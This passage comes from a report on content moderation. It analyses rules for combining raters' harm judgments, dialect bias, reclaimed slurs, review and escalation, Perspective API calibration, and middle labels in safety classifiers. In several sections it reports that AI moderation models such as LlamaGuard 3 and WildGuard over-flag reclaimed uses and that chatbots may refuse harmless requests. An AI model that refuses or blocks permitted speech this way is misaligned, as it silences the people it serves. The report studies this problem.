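| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 63% | 4% |

Telling raters the author's likely race would reduce removals by about two-thirds under the majority rule, but by only a fifth under the any-rater rule. These figures assume that raters judge independently. Real raters would agree more often, since some tweets offend many people and others offend nobody, so the differences between the rules would be smaller. Dialect alone had no statistically significant effect on whether workers themselves were offended.

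The experiment also doesn't show that the better-informed ratings were more accurate. The sample included tweets from every toxicity category, and workers may have become more lenient toward real abuse as well as harmless slang. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings from AAE speakers would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

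Removing prejudiced raters probably wouldn't solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Most of the differences between raters must have other causes, and unfamiliarity with the dialect is an obvious candidate.

Raising the threshold can protect a joke that one rater in ten misreads, but not one like post B, which most outsiders misread.

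### Telling AI systems who is speaking

Automated reviewers have used extra information less reliably than the human raters did. When Dorn and colleagues told three language models that a group member had written a post, the models' performance improved little. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised the share of flags that were correct to 31 percent for GPT-3.5 and 40 percent for LLaMA 2, so most flags were still wrong. These models are several generations old.

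Chance and Chang gave their systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage. This corrected more mistakes than it caused in Google's Gemma 2, but caused more than it corrected in Llama 3. They also added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy to the instructions for ShieldGemma, a moderation model that estimates the probability of a violation. Its average estimate fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and 6 points for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma mainly became more lenient rather than better at telling the two uses apart, so it would wrongly block less but also miss more abuse.

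### Discounting outsiders' objections

A platform could also count outsiders' ratings at less than full weight. If each member's rating counts as 1 and each outsider's as *w*, the weighted share of objections is

(objecting members + *w* × objecting outsiders) / (all members + *w* × all outsiders)

With *w* at 0.5, the share is 52 percent for post A, 44 percent for post B and 12 percent for post C. A majority threshold then removes post A, the insult, and keeps the other two. Any weight below about 0.55 would give the same result.

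A low threshold leaves much less room for error. If a weighted share of 10 percent were enough to block, the joke would stay up only if an outsider's rating counted for about a twentieth of a member's or less. The platform would then effectively be asking only members, and it would do better to recruit more of them than to collect outsiders' ratings and nearly ignore them.

The discount on outsiders' objections also has to vary with the post. Their objections to a threat, or to a post revealing a stranger's home address, are no less reliable than members' objections. A friendly greeting in African American English targets nobody, but people outside the dialect may find it rude, so the platform would have to give extra weight to people who speak the dialect rather than to a targeted group.

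### Letting members overrule a removal

A counter-veto would let the group concerned keep a post up despite other people's objections. Suppose the platform blocks a post that draws any objection, unless at least half of the group's members have no objection. This rule gives the right answer on all three example posts, but only by making outsiders' objections irrelevant. It blocks a post exactly when more than half of the members object, so it is the same as a majority vote among members.

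Combining the counter-veto with a majority threshold for all raters would keep the joke up but wouldn't remove the insult, because only 40 percent of all raters object to the insult and a counter-veto can only keep posts up.

Members of a community often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so a few of them could use a counter-veto to keep up a post that most of the community would want removed. A counter-veto might work better for whole categories of speech, such as non-threatening uses of a dialect, because more people could discuss each category at length before the platform applied their decision to individual posts.

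A counter-veto would also need to consider who wrote the post, since an outsider could copy a member's joke word for word. Platforms often don't know who belongs to a group, and asking can endanger people who hide their identity for safety, as some transgender and non-binary people do. Group members can also use slurs in harmful ways. Dorn and colleagues' annotators were more likely to see harm in a member's post when it used the slur to label other people.

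### Refusals by chatbots

A chatbot can over-block by refusing a harmless request, such as a question about the history of a reclaimed word. Chance and Chang's results for WildGuard suggest how this could happen, because a developer who used the filter to screen messages would block all the reclaimed uses tested. But the test messages were social media posts, and WildGuard might treat a question about such a post differently. The general-purpose models in the audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, labelled posts rather than answering requests, so their error rates don't show how often they would refuse a request. These models also date from 2024, and newer chatbots may interpret the same posts more accurately.

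Another moderation model in the audit shows that a sensible written policy isn't enough to prevent over-flagging. LlamaGuard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed slur used between group members doesn't meet this definition, but the model still frequently flagged reclaimed uses, usually as hate.

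The audit compares finished systems and doesn't test rules for combining ratings. Ali and colleagues did train models on ratings combined in different ways, but measured toxicity rather than refusals. To test whether a minority veto makes a chatbot refuse more harmless questions about Black, gay or Muslim people, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same ratings, combined under different rules, and compare how often each copy refuses the same harmless questions.

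### Losing speech without removing it

All the evidence so far concerns posts that people or systems wrongly flag. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) uses a model to show how moderation could reduce a minority's speech without removing any acceptable posts. The minority in the model is ideological, such as supporters of the less popular party on a platform.

In the model, every user belongs to one of two camps, writes either toxic or civil posts, and cannot switch. The platform removes a fixed share of toxic posts and no civil ones. Every surviving post has the same reach, which grows when fewer other posts compete for attention. Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the opposing camp, and authors post more when they expect likes and less when they expect hostility.

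For the author of a civil post, these assumptions make the average value of reaching one more reader

(2 + *ω*) / 4 − *s* × *α* × (1 − *ω*) / 2

Here *s* is the share of readers in the opposing camp, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is how much readers care about ideology compared with toxicity. *ω* measures how much a hostile response discourages the author. When *ω* is −1, a hostile response discourages the author as much as a like encourages them.

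Suppose the camps make up 75 and 25 percent of users, *α* is 0.5 and *ω* is −1. An extra reader is then worth 0.125 to a majority author and −0.125 to a minority author. When the platform removes toxic posts, civil posts from both camps reach more people. Majority authors then post more, but minority authors post less because most of their new readers are opponents. With the same camp sizes and *ω*, civil minority authors withdraw whenever *α* is above one-third, and both camps post more if it is lower.

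The result holds whichever camp has more toxic users, but it depends on people reacting strongly to the other side's civil posts. The model also leaves out an important benefit of moderation, since protecting minority authors from abusive replies could encourage them to post. In the model, the platform moderates only posts, and toxic replies don't drive anyone away. Bao and Liu argue that moderating reactions would weaken the effect but not remove it, as long as hostility still discouraged authors enough.

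Showing posts mainly to readers who share the author's ideology protects minority authors from hostility, but it also reduces their audience and can encourage toxic authors. In the model, this practice helps civil minority authors only when readers care a lot about ideology.

Bao and Liu warn that user flags, which are not part of the model, could make matters worse if people report views they dislike as toxic. A realistic version with flags would have to let the platform remove some civil posts and also include the penalty or humiliation of having a legitimate post removed. In the current model, an author whose post is removed loses only the responses it would have received, so an author who expected mostly hostility would be better off if the platform took the post down.

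### Removal and abuse can both silence people

Besides the heckler's veto, a free-expression argument against low thresholds is that the losses often fall on people with little influence over the rules. The studies of dialect, slurs and accounts of racism support this argument. Removal can also affect people who only witness it. Lee found that seeing a platform suppress accounts of discrimination made bystanders feel more alienated from the community and the platform. In the project's experiment, Black Americans experienced such harm.

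Stricter enforcement can also quiet people who weren't the main problem. Bao and Liu cite research on Reddit's 2020 ban of several toxic communities. Some toxic users became more active afterwards, but most users, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped. Reddit had closed the places where they talked, so the decline doesn't show that they feared moderation or that removing individual posts would have the same effect.

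Supporters of stricter moderation reply that abuse silences people too, and that members of marginalized groups are especially likely to leave a discussion that turns abusive. Surveys cited by Bao and Liu make this plausible. Four in ten Americans have experienced online harassment, and about 22 percent of creators avoid saying things about themselves or their beliefs because they fear negative reactions. Bao and Liu also cite a study in which hate speech nearly doubled after Twitter relaxed its rules in 2022. None of these figures measures how many people would speak more if a platform removed more abuse, and some of the negative reactions that creators fear are presumably civil disagreement.

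*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* tested a milder intervention, which mainly reminded people to stay civil by emphasising moderation. It did not make comments less toxic, although toxicity was already low and the study had limited statistical power. Rewarding people for commenting made participation somewhat more equal. The researchers think that removing or penalising toxic comments might have reduced toxicity, so the result is a reason to doubt reminders but does not support leaving abuse up.

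Each argument is strongest for a different kind of post. Removing post B silences members of the group, while leaving up post A, which targets them, may drive them away. Sabadin and colleagues make a similar point about dialects. Making a system less sensitive so that it stops flagging a dialect also weakens protection for that dialect's speakers, while making it more sensitive without better data silences more of them.

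## When should a disputed item get a milder response or a second review?

Much of the conflict between the rules so far comes from having only two actions. If a platform must either remove a post or leave it untouched, one more objection can move it from no restriction to full removal. A three-zone rule allows items below a low threshold, blocks items above a high one, and gives the rest a milder response. With thresholds of 20 and 60 percent of raters objecting, post C (the policy criticism, 10 percent) stays up, while post A (the coded insult, 40 percent) and post B (the reclaimed joke, 55 percent) fall in the middle zone.

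In the middle zone, the platform can put a warning in front of the post, show it to fewer people, let users filter it out, or ask someone to review it. Raters often prefer milder actions to removal, as Atreja and colleagues found with misleading news. Filtering depends on labels, such as the "intolerant", "rude" and "threat" labels that the social network Bluesky's moderation service uses, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). These labels let one person hide rude posts while another reads them. But if post B were labeled "intolerant" because outsiders misread it, everyone who filters out intolerance would miss the joke without knowing it had been hidden.

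### Comparing four actions

Suppose a post has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, and that leaving up a harmful post or removing a harmless one is a loss of 10 points. A warning reduces the loss from a harmful post to 5 points, but putting one on a harmless post is a loss of 1 point. A review uses staff time worth 1 point, and the reviewer misjudges 15 percent of posts.

| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
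|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Remove | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Warn | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Review, then leave up or remove | 2.5 on average | 2.5 on average | 2.5 |

The warning costs less than leaving the post up or removing it because it limits the damage either way. It would lose this advantage if it barely worked. Let *a* be the share of removal's cost that a warning imposes on a harmless post, and *b* the share of the harm that gets past the warning. There is a range of probabilities in which warning is the best immediate action only if

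*a* + *b* < 1

Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If 95 percent of the harm got past the warning, the sum would be 1.05, and either leaving the post up or removing it would always be better than adding the warning.

Reviewing an item pays when

cost of review < expected cost of the best immediate action − expected cost after review

If the platform can only leave the post up or remove it, the best immediate action loses 4 points and the reviewer's mistakes lose 1.5, so a review is worth up to 2.5 points. If the platform can also add a warning, a review is worth only 1.1 points, barely enough to justify one. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives a complete rule for this example. The platform leaves the post up when the probability is below 17 percent, adds a warning from 17 to about 38 percent, sends the post for review from there to 75 percent, and removes it above that.

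Reviewing near-certain cases can make decisions worse, even when review is free. If a post has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.5 points, while following a reviewer who errs 15 percent of the time has an expected loss of 1.5. The idea of declining to decide uncertain cases comes from Chow's rejection rule for classifiers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points that also include the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate.

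### Disagreements a reviewer can't settle

The 40 percent in this example is the chance that the post is harmful, which a reviewer can investigate. Suppose instead that the post hurts 40 percent of people, who each lose 10 points if it stays up, and that everyone else loses 10 if it comes down. The average loss is then 4 points per person if the post stays up and 6 if it comes down, whatever a reviewer concludes. A review would add 1 point to that loss without preventing any of it. A warning still helps because it reduces the loss for both groups.

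This is a reason to choose the response based on why people disagree. Another reviewer can catch a careless rating or look up the conversation around a post. But when people understand a post and disagree about how much offence to tolerate, a single reviewer replaces all their ratings with one vote. If the platform picked a reviewer at random from the 20 raters, it would remove post A 40 percent of the time and post B 55 percent of the time. A reviewer from the group would get both right, so the choice of reviewer matters more than simply having another review.

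Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested a way to treat ambiguity and disagreement between people separately. They measured how much each contributed to the uncertainty about an item, then either added context or had raters deliberate. For the most uncertain tenth of online comments, ambiguity fell by 25.7 percent and disagreement about toxicity by 11.2 percent. On a task with less at stake, judging how similar two words are, disagreement fell by 22.2 percent. Discussion therefore helps somewhat with toxicity, but most of the disagreement remains.

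### Classifiers that defer to people

No platform can collect 20 ratings for every post, so most need software to choose what people review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of choosing. A classifier could send moderators the comments it scored as most toxic, which was common practice, or the ones it was least sure about, with scores near 0.5. They tested review capacities from 0.1 to 20 percent of all comments. Sending the uncertain comments consistently gave better overall results, and on Wikipedia discussions it helped more than any change of model. The gain follows from a simple formula:

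combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed items the model got wrong

If a model judges 90 percent of comments correctly, and moderators review a tenth of all comments, 40 percent of which the model had misjudged, combined accuracy is 94 percent. This assumes that moderators are always right. If they erred on 15 percent of the comments they reviewed, combined accuracy would be 92.5 percent.

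A classifier can also be wrong with high confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that this may happen with reclaimed words and replies that challenge abuse, because models learn to associate certain words with toxicity. Post B might then be removed without a moderator seeing it.

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, therefore add a second reason for review. Their system sends a comment to a moderator if the classifier can't rule out either label, or if it predicts that raters would disagree by more than an adjustable amount. They measure disagreement as

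1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

where *p* is the share of raters who call the comment toxic. The score is 0.8 for post A, 0.9 for post B and 0.2 for post C, so a threshold of 0.5 would send the insult and the joke to review. But a coded insult that only a tenth of raters recognised would also score 0.2, even if those raters were the entire targeted group. To catch it, a platform would have to look at each group's share of objectors separately. An any-group rule is much less dangerous as a trigger for review than as a trigger for removal, because a false alarm then costs a reviewer's time instead of someone's speech.

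Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They trained a small model to predict when a language model had made a moderation mistake, based on the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or a gap in the policy. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to revise the guidelines.

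With GPT-4o-mini moderating English texts, this method sent 148 items to reviewers, while the best simple measure of confidence sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report that costs fell from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Their figures imply that a review costs about 54 cents, so 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. A rough recalculation from their accuracy figures puts the total near $118, compared with $127 for no reviews and more than $200 for the simple measure. On short videos, the method predicted errors better for some language models and worse for others.

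The saving is small because a review cost about 64 percent as much as a mistake, whose price the researchers estimated from the customers a company would lose. If the price of leaving up an insult also included the harm to its targets, many more reviews would be worthwhile.

### Sending likely disputes to a panel

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built Venire, a system that reserves panels for the cases most likely to need them. Volunteer moderators on Reddit usually decide alone, although one audit found that they disagreed about 23 percent of comments. Venire learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote. For a new comment, it predicts each moderator's vote and may recommend a panel, which decides by majority vote.

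Koshy and colleagues tested the predictions by simulation, using the same toxicity ratings as Chen and Lee. For each comment, they picked one of its five raters as the first moderator. If the comment went to a panel, another rater gave a second opinion, and a third broke any tie. A decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of all five raters.

The best strategy was to use a panel for the comments where the first moderator's decision differed most from the predicted majority. Using panels for just over 30 percent of comments was enough to make decisions about as consistent as using one for every comment. Since each panel adds one or two people, this takes between 1.3 and about 1.6 moderators per comment on average, compared with 2 to 3 if every comment gets a panel.

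Choosing comments by predicted disagreement alone uncovered more disputes than choosing at random, but it did not seem to improve consistency. The arithmetic of small panels explains much of this.

| Split among the five raters | One moderator matches the majority | A panel of three matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% |

Panels help most when one moderator disagrees with the others, and less when opinion is almost evenly divided. About 30 percent of the comments split three to two. If every comment went to a panel, the panel's decision should therefore match the majority about 91 percent of the time. A single moderator's decision should match it between 74 and 88 percent of the time, depending on how many of the other comments had one dissenter.

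Koshy and colleagues also ran a harder, more realistic test, in which 34 crowd workers applied a real rule against rudeness and hostility from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. Each training comment had only one label, as in ordinary moderation records. Matching the results of sending every comment to a panel required panels for about 60 percent of comments. The model was 62 percent accurate at predicting which comments would be disputed, about the same as the workers.

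Consistency in these tests means agreement with the majority, which may not protect a targeted group. A moderator who recognises the harm in post A and removes it disagrees with 60 percent of the raters, while one who keeps it disagrees with 40 percent. The best-performing strategy would therefore flag the removal sooner than the decision to keep the post. The panel's verdict would still depend on how many members of the targeted group took part.

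Six moderators tried Venire on real comments. Five said they would consider a panel when the model's predictions differed from their own decision, and four used a match as a reason not to call one. Skipping the panel saves work, but if the moderator and the model are wrong in the same way, nobody else will review the comment.

### Using AI reviewers to find disputes

A platform without records of individual votes could use several AI reviewers instead. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) prompted five copies of one language model to judge posts from different perspectives: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove the post and explained why. Wawer and Chudziak then measured how similar the explanations were, and counted the panel as agreeing if at least four copies made the same decision.

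They tested this on 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection that records each human annotator's rating.

| AI reviewers' decisions | Their explanations | Items | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |

Human annotators disagreed most when the AI reviewers gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. Wawer and Chudziak measured how well the method finds disputes by calculating how often it ranked an item from the quarter with the most human disagreement above an item from the rest. This figure, known as AUROC, was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.50. Using only how evenly the five votes split (vote entropy) gave 0.66, and a classifier trained on 200 items with known human disagreement gave 0.73.

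The explanations therefore add some information without any training on human ratings, but the method is far from precise. The AI reviewers split on 762 of the 1,000 items, so if a platform sent every split to a person, people would review about three-quarters of this sample. Automating decisions when the AI reviewers agree for similar reasons also looks unsafe, because humans disagreed more about those items than about items on which the AI reviewers agreed for different reasons. That comparison is uncertain because there were only 41 such items.

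Reviewers who give similar reasons but reach different conclusions don't necessarily disagree about values. In one of the study's examples, a comment accused unnamed people of losing touch with reality and destroying what "we" had built. Reviewers focused on harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and law wanted to keep it. They may have weighed the same concerns differently, or the comment may have been unclear because nobody knew who "these people" were. Identifying the target might settle the disagreement if the comment was unclear, but not if the reviewers weighed the concerns differently.

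Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't identify why humans disagree, and they didn't test what happens after escalation. Predicting human disagreement doesn't show that sending an item to a person improves the decision. Testing this would require comparing decisions with and without escalation, preferably against the judgments of the people the posts target.

### Who should make the second decision?

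In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users moderation decisions about posts chosen mostly because people disagreed about them. They randomly varied whether the post stayed up and whether the decision supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants rated each process on trust, fairness and three other aspects of legitimacy, on a combined scale that spanned 20 points.

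Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms, 1.7 points higher than juries, and 1.0 point higher than contractors, though the difference from contractors could be due to chance. Agreement with the outcome had a much larger effect, about 7.4 points. In a survey experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* also found that agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect.

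An expert review can make an unwelcome decision somewhat easier to accept, but it won't satisfy most people who wanted the opposite. Pan and colleagues assigned outcomes at random, so the experts had no chance to earn trust by making better decisions. The participants were also bystanders, and only 3 percent were Black, so the results are weak evidence of whom the targets of racist posts would trust.

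### Delay, workload and exposure

A harmful post does damage while it waits for review. In the numerical example, if a fifth of the harm occurs before the reviewer decides, the expected loss from review rises from 2.5 to about 3.2 points, and a warning becomes the better choice. A platform could also show a warning during the wait, or hide the post temporarily if the possible harm is severe. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that a decision after three days hardly matters because the discussion has moved on. Another suggested using panels for appeals so that they wouldn't delay the first decision.

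*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes sending a post to review only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it causes for other posts. The paper cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms often review everything between two fixed scores, so a surge of borderline posts creates a long queue. The proposed method estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the range of scores sent to review narrows when reviewers are busy and widens when they are free. It also reserves some reviews for posts that would most improve the classifier, which otherwise learns only from the kinds of posts already being sent to review.

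Reviewers also have to read the abuse. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that disguises the target and offensive wording of hateful posts and lets moderators click to reveal the originals. This may spare them some exposure in obvious cases. But to judge a coded insult or a reclaimed slur, a reviewer has to see the exact words and the target, so the tool offers the least protection on the posts that most need review.

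Warnings leave the post available to everyone willing to click. *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Bridgland and colleagues, which found that Instagram's sensitive-content screens don't deter vulnerable users from viewing distressing material. Warnings might even attract attention. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents played social media users who decided whether to reshare posts. Adding a warning made one chain of reshares 45 percent larger on average, and the chain grew under all 15 combinations of wording and position. Two other chains changed by 2 percent or less on average, and a harmless comparison chain shrank by 7 percent. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is a reason to test a warning before relying on it.

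Even a filter that works perfectly protects only the person who uses it. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites research linking online hate to depression and anxiety among its targets, worse attitudes toward targeted groups, and violence offline. If a member filters out post A, neighbors and classmates can still read it and act on it. Filtering could also make the insult harder to catch, because the members who no longer see it are the most likely to recognise and report it.

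## What should the people who use the labels be told?

One organisation often collects harm ratings and another acts on them. Dataset publishers and classifier vendors supply labels to app developers, researchers and operators of comment sections, who decide what to block. A provider can resolve disagreement among raters before supplying a label, or report the disagreement with the label. The table shows six things a provider could report about post A (the coded insult) and post B (the reclaimed joke).

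| What the provider reports | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Not harmful | Harmful |
| Average score, 0 to 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Soft label | 40% object, 60% don't | 55% object, 45% don't |
| 95% interval for the share who object | 22% to 61% | 34% to 74% |
| "Disputed" category (20% to 80% object) | Disputed | Disputed |
| Breakdown by group | 5 of 5 members, 3 of 15 others | 0 of 5 members, 11 of 15 others |

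The verdict is wrong for both posts, and the soft label makes the joke look worse than the insult. The average ranks them correctly, but a post that fourteen people scored 1 and six scored 2 would also average 1.3, and nobody would consider that post severe. The "disputed" category doesn't distinguish the joke from the insult. Only the breakdown shows who objects, but it omits how strongly, so it is most useful to pass on the number of people in each group who gave each score. Users can calculate every row of the table from those counts.

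### Too few raters or real disagreement

The interval in the table is a Wilson interval, which gives the range of population shares that fit reasonably well with a sample. If a share *p* of *n* raters object, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Post A's interval includes 50 percent, so twenty ratings can't rule out that most people would object to it, whatever the majority verdict was. For the five members, all of whom objected, the interval runs from 57 to 100 percent. For the fifteen others it runs from 7 to 45 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. (The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give the members a range of 100 to 100 percent, as if five people had settled what the whole group thinks.)

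Collecting more ratings narrows the interval but doesn't make people agree. If 40 percent of raters object, the interval runs from 12 to 77 percent with 5 raters, 33 to 47 percent with 200, and 38 to 42 percent with 2,000. The chance that two randomly chosen people would answer differently is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true share who object. If *p* is 40 percent, that chance is 48 percent however many raters the provider hires. A wide interval is therefore a reason to get more ratings, but if the interval is narrow and around 40 percent, people are divided and the user has to choose a decision rule.

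The interval reflects only the chance variation in which raters were sampled. If 2,000 raters from the wrong population all missed the code in post A, they would produce a narrow interval around a misleadingly low share. When a classifier scores a post that nobody has rated, its errors add further uncertainty. A score of 0.5 might mean that half of readers would object, or that the model can't distinguish whether nearly everyone or almost no one would object. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a widely used classifier, argues that a toxicity score should reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is.

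### What a Perspective score means

The classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and lets the user choose the threshold. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

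Users could read the score as a kind of soft label. According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation posted by ModsysML, a company that builds on the service, 3 to 10 raters judged each training comment, and a comment that 6 of 10 called toxic got a label of 0.6. In the documentation, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* described the same idea when Jigsaw published the individual ratings behind one of its datasets, which gave researchers much more detail than the service's single score.

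The documentation also suggests that thresholds depend on staffing. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review, while a large publisher might spend extra time on comments between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. If Perspective predicted post A's ratings perfectly, it would give the insult a score of 0.40. The large publisher would look at it closely, and the small site would publish it without review.

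In practice the score is harder to interpret. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, call the output a toxicity probability, which could mean either the share of readers who would object or the chance that the comment counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say that it does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Few real comment sections have such a high proportion of toxic comments. If a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of toxicity in such a balanced dataset, the same evidence implies a chance of only about 21 percent on a site where one comment in ten is toxic.

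An older test found a gap of about that size. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five trained annotators judge each of 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK election. The tweets were spread evenly across the range of Perspective scores. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to roughly a 20 percent chance that the majority would call the tweet toxic. If 70 percent of readers objected to such tweets, a majority of five readers would object 84 percent of the time.

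Vidgen and Staton's team corrected the scores with a fitted curve, which reduced the average squared error on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. But the curve depends on whose labels it is fitted to. The most lenient of the five annotators found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and the strictest found 103, so a score fitted to one of them would mislead someone who shared the other's standards. The choice of threshold also matters a lot. In the team's example of a candidate who received little abuse, Ivan Lewis, ten tweets scored above 0.7 and only two above 0.8.

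The same threshold can produce different decisions after the scoring model is retrained. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, which Jigsaw had retrained without giving users version numbers. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by roughly half. A platform that kept its threshold would have ended up with a much more permissive policy without deciding to.

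### Labels for ambiguous content

Some providers add a third label between safe and unsafe. Nvidia's Aegis datasets of conversations with chatbots include "Needs Caution", which annotators choose when they are unsure or lack context. In the first version, *AEGIS* (2024), models could return this label for an ambiguous message instead of blocking it. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) explains that Nvidia also trained a permissive model, which treated ambiguous items as safe, and defensive models, which treated them as unsafe.

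*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to let the people who use the labels decide whether "Needs Caution" counts as safe or unsafe. People who use a chatbot for gaming may welcome dark humor that a business would not want in its product. At least three annotators judged each item, and their most common label was "Needs Caution" for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people annotated. The share of the collection that is safe is 48 percent if those items count as safe and 35 percent if they count as unsafe.

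But the dataset's users get that choice only if they train their own model. The models that Ghosh and Varshney's team trained output only "safe" or "unsafe", and they treat every "Needs Caution" item as safe. The team left a defensive version for future work. A developer who installs one of these models can't tell which of its "safe" outputs the annotators had doubts about.

The "Needs Caution" label also measures how unsure each annotator is, which is different from how much annotators disagree with each other. Suppose the twenty raters in the example could choose this label, but none did because each was sure of their answer. Post A would get twelve "safe" ratings and eight "unsafe" ones, and its final label would be "safe". A coded insult is especially likely to produce this result, because outsiders who don't know the code have no reason to feel unsure.

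Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, does pass its middle label, "Controversial", on to developers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. Developers can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores on prompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught, and a perfect score is 100.

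| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven English test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Neither mode is better overall, because the test sets are labeled by different standards. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial prompts. The changes in score between modes imply that more than 45 percent of the controversial prompts in Aegis are labeled unsafe, compared with fewer than 35 percent of those in OpenAI's set. One reason may be that evaluations on Aegis count ambiguous items as unsafe.

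This is good evidence that a single safe/unsafe threshold can't suit every policy. It also shows that a middle label helps only users who know which policy they want. The report's headline average for this model is 90.0, but that figure uses the better mode for each test set. A developer who had to pick one mode for everything would get about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival model with no such setting.

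### When the disagreement is between models

"Controversial" sounds like a statement about people, but the Qwen Team derived the label from disagreements between models. It started with training examples labeled safe or unsafe, mostly by other Qwen models whose votes it checked against a small set of human labels. It then proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the examples into two halves.
2. Train two models on the first half, changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples so that one model is strict and the other is lenient.
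3. Have both models judge the second half, and label an example "Controversial" if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model then helped to correct errors in the labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about step 2. It first says that adding safe examples made a model more permissive, then says that the strict model had the extra safe examples. One of these descriptions is presumably a mistake, and anyone reproducing the label would have to find out which.

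In either case, the "Controversial" label marks examples near the boundary the models learned between safe and unsafe. If the original labels called coded insults safe, both models would probably learn to accept them, and post A would be labeled "Safe" rather than "Controversial". The five AI reviewers in the earlier escalation study were also only a moderate guide to human disagreement. A developer who reads "Controversial" as "many people would object" is assuming something the Qwen Team did not test.

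*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses disagreement between models to build a finer safety scale. Its dataset has 1.5 million items covering images, requests about those images, and chatbot replies. Three safety models judge each request and reply. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has three possible answers and the other two have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The paper sorts these into five levels: safe core, safe-leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed and unsafe core. The two core levels require all three models to agree.

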